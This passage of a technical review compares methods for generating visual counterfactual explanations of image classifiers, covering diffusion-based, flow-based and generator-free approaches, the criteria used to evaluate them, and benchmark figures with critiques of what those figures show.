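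A null result is therefore more informative when reported as a range. If half of the trees disappeared and the corrected change lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the effect of removing all of them lies between −0.02 and 0.02, as long as the effect is proportional to the share removed. The experimenter can also run the same edited pictures through a classifier deliberately trained to depend on trees. If that classifier's score does not change either, the editor is at fault. This check is more specific than the positive test that Goyal and colleagues proposed, in which the edit changes the class label, because it tests the editor on the concept in question.

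Sometimes the training data prevent the test, as with the door in the sky. No correction helps, because there is no suitable picture to test with. The problem is most serious when the generator and the classifier learned from the same photographs, because the generator may be unable to separate the concepts that the classifier confuses. Recombined scenes can get around this limit.

### Judging explanations by more than closeness and realism

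Researchers have usually judged searched counterfactuals by how realistic they look and how little they differ from the original. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that these criteria are too narrow. A blurry picture that correctly reveals a classifier's shortcut is more useful than a sharp one that does not. They propose three further criteria, adapted from a 1993 paper on explaining expert systems:

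- Fidelity means that the edit reflects what the classifier generally responds to, and not a local quirk. One test is whether an edit that flips the classifier also flips a second network trained to imitate it. Another is whether the edits change the cue that the classifier relies on most.
- Understandability means that few attributes change. If Δ lists the changes in all measured attributes, the score is 1 minus the average size of the other changes divided by the largest. If hair colour changes by 0.8 and two other attributes change by 0.1 each, it is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875.
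- Sufficiency means that different counterfactuals for the same picture reveal different cues. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attribute changes in two of them.

Bender's team compared four methods based on diffusion models. DiME adds noise to a picture, then removes it, using the classifier's gradient to steer the result. FastDiME is a quicker approximation of DiME. ACE is the filtered attack from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, and SCE is the team's own method. Each cell in the table gives the share of pictures whose label flipped, then the share of those flips that also worked on the imitating network.

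| Method | Smiling faces | Smiling faces with a planted tag | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0% / 98.0% | 34.0% / 55.9% | 56.5% / 29.2% |
| DiME | 100% / 91.0% | 88.5% / 12.4% | 93.0% / 44.6% |
| FastDiME | 100% / 78.0% | 57.5% / 14.8% | 77.5% / 60.0% |
| SCE | 81.0% / 92.6% | 94.0% / 100% | 53.0% / 100% |

In one test, a corner mark resembling a copyright tag was correlated with smiling. The editing method DiME flipped one network's label on 88.5% of the pictures, but only 12.4% of those edits also flipped a second network's label, which is about 11% of all the pictures. A high flip rate can therefore come mostly from edits that exploit peculiarities of one network.

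An edit can also fail to change the main cue, as happened with a simpler dataset. Each picture contained a square on a plain background, and the classifier had learned to rely on the background's brightness instead of the square. On a measure of whether edits changed the main cue, where 100% matches the classifier's real behaviour, DiME scored 0%, so anyone who trusted its pictures would have looked for the fault in the wrong place. FastDiME scored 7.4%, ACE 36.7% and SCE 103.9%.

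The comparison somewhat favours SCE, which searches for edits with the help of an imitating network. The test uses a different imitating network, but it is similar to the one that guided SCE's edits. The test would also miss a hidden texture that fooled both networks. The understandability score doesn't include artefacts either, because it covers only named attributes, which for faces are the 40 outputs of another classifier.

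Bender and colleagues also measured whether the counterfactuals help to repair a classifier. A simulated user who knew the correct answers reviewed the pictures, and they retrained the classifier on the corrected data. The gain is the share of the original errors that retraining removed, so raising accuracy from 80% to 90% counts as 50%. On the faces with a planted tag, the gain was 69.6% with SCE and 3.0% with DiME. This is good evidence that SCE's pictures contained the information needed for the repair, but a real person might not recognise it.

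*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a later paper from the same group, counts a flip only if the intended feature also changed in the edited picture. One experiment used a classifier that distinguished railway freight cars from passenger cars. A feature automatically labelled "tracks" stood for a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. Editing another, labelled "bin", changed the body of the car. Comparing the pictures before and after each edit corrected both labels.

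### Diffusion and flow models

Bender's results show that using a diffusion model as the generator reduces the risk of misleading edits but does not remove it. When the team tested SCE on the squares without its diffusion model, the share of flips that also worked on the imitating network fell from 96.1% to 41.4%.

Flow models offer another way to make counterfactuals. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, apply one to the latent vector of a picture:

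1. An encoder or GAN inversion finds the picture's latent vector.
2. The flow runs backwards under the label that the classifier currently gives the picture. This strips out information about that class.
3. The flow runs forwards under the target label, which adds information about the new class.
4. The program repeats small steps of this kind until the classifier's answer changes.

On handwritten digits, the method reached the target class in 98.7% of cases, compared with 82.8% for a method that searches a latent space by gradient descent and 94.2% for a generator conditioned on the classifier's output, the type that includes StylEx. The flow also preserved the digits' area, slant and thickness better than both. These results are encouraging, but handwritten digits have little background or lighting that an edit could change unintentionally.

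A second version, which Cao and colleagues call reliable, continues past the classifier's boundary to make the picture more typical of its new class. They tested it with a galaxy classifier trained on 20% of the available pictures. Adding ordinary counterfactuals to the training data lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. The reliable pictures are therefore better training examples, but their extra changes are a drawback in an audit because they may involve features that the classifier never uses.

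Cao's team also edited faces 1,024 pixels wide, but used a GAN, StyleGAN3, to generate them. The flow changed only the latent vectors, so the edits were still limited to what the GAN could generate. Increasing the number of steps from five to 20 raised the share of faces that reached the target label from 70.6% to 99.3%. It also raised the average LPIPS distance from the original from 0.149 to 0.180, which means that the edits succeeded more often but changed more of the picture. The experiment did not compare the method with any other.

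*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) changes pixels directly instead of using a GAN. Its flow model learns from pairs of similar pictures from two classes, such as a frog and a ship, and is given both labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object, it reached the target class in every case, compared with 99.0% for C3LT, a GAN-based method. The difference in realism was larger. CounterFlow had an FID of 62.5 against real pictures of the target class, while C3LT had 115.0, and a lower FID indicates greater realism.

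FastDiME reached the target class in only 16% of cases on CIFAR-10, although it had flipped every label in Bender's test on smiling faces. Changing a frog into a ship is much harder than removing a smile, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide. How methods rank on one task is therefore weak evidence of how they will rank on another.

Reaching the target class also doesn't explain why the classifier changed its answer. In most of the examples that Sevellec and colleagues show, the label flips early between the original and the finished picture. The later steps make the new object look plausible but aren't needed for the flip. An auditor would learn more from the picture at which the label first changed, though it might look less realistic.

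In another experiment, Sevellec and colleagues deliberately impaired the classifier, lowering its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%, and trained CounterFlow again. It still reached the target class every time, and its FID values changed by less than two points. They take this as a sign that the method does not need an accurate classifier. But one would expect the same result if the flow mainly learned how frogs differ from ships, in which case its pictures would reveal little about either the original classifier or the impaired one.

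They acknowledge that their experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. They explain that a comparison on ImageNet would require 499,500 C3LT models, one for each pair of its 1,000 classes. ImageNet also has only 50 validation pictures per class, too few for a reliable FID. In an image 32 pixels wide, a change the size of an earring or a smudge may cover less than a pixel, so these results cannot show whether flows reduce such leakage in ordinary photographs.

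### Editing without a separate generator

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) start from the classifier's own features. They treat the boundary between two classes as a mirror and move a picture's feature vector straight towards its reflection on the other side. The two classes are equally likely at the halfway point, and their probabilities have swapped by the reflection. The classifier alone determines this edit, but turning the new features into a picture still takes a trained decoder. When they rewarded the decoder only for staying close to the original, it added imperceptible noise that changed the label, so they had to replace that part of the training.

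*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* goes further and uses no generator at all, because changes that come from a generator can be mistaken for evidence about the classifier. To turn a scan that the classifier labels "healthy" into one that it labels "diseased", the method works as follows:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels "diseased".
2. Look up the smallest set of pixels that explains that label. A program has identified it beforehand by covering different parts of the scan and running the classifier again.
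3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, and move the pixel values inside it step by step towards values from that set.
4. If the label doesn't change, try a larger rectangle. If it does, smooth the edges and stop.

The experiments used 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions, and compared the method with a GAN and a diffusion model. On the brain scans, the better version of the method changed the label in 85% of cases while staying within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. The GAN also changed most of the labels, but its pictures differed far more from the originals. They were unusually similar to one another, which suggests that the GAN had learned one standard way to make a scan look diseased. On the skin lesions, the GAN and the diffusion model both changed more labels than the new method when larger changes to the pictures were allowed.

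These results support the concern about generators, but they do not show that the new pictures explain the classifier better. An edit counts as a success if it changes the label and stays close to the original, and an adversarial example would do both. The paper partly accepts this, since it aims to expose any small change that alters the diagnosis, even one with no medical meaning. The second step also shares the weakness of grey fills, because it usually covers parts of the scan with a single value, typically zero.

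An edit made by a formula instead of a generator can also leave artefacts. A rectangle of altered pixels can have hard edges, and smoothing may not remove them all. The auditor could easily make a sham edit by using the same rectangle but moving the pixel values by the same amount towards those of another healthy scan. If the label still changed to "diseased", the patch itself would be a more likely cause than any sign of disease.
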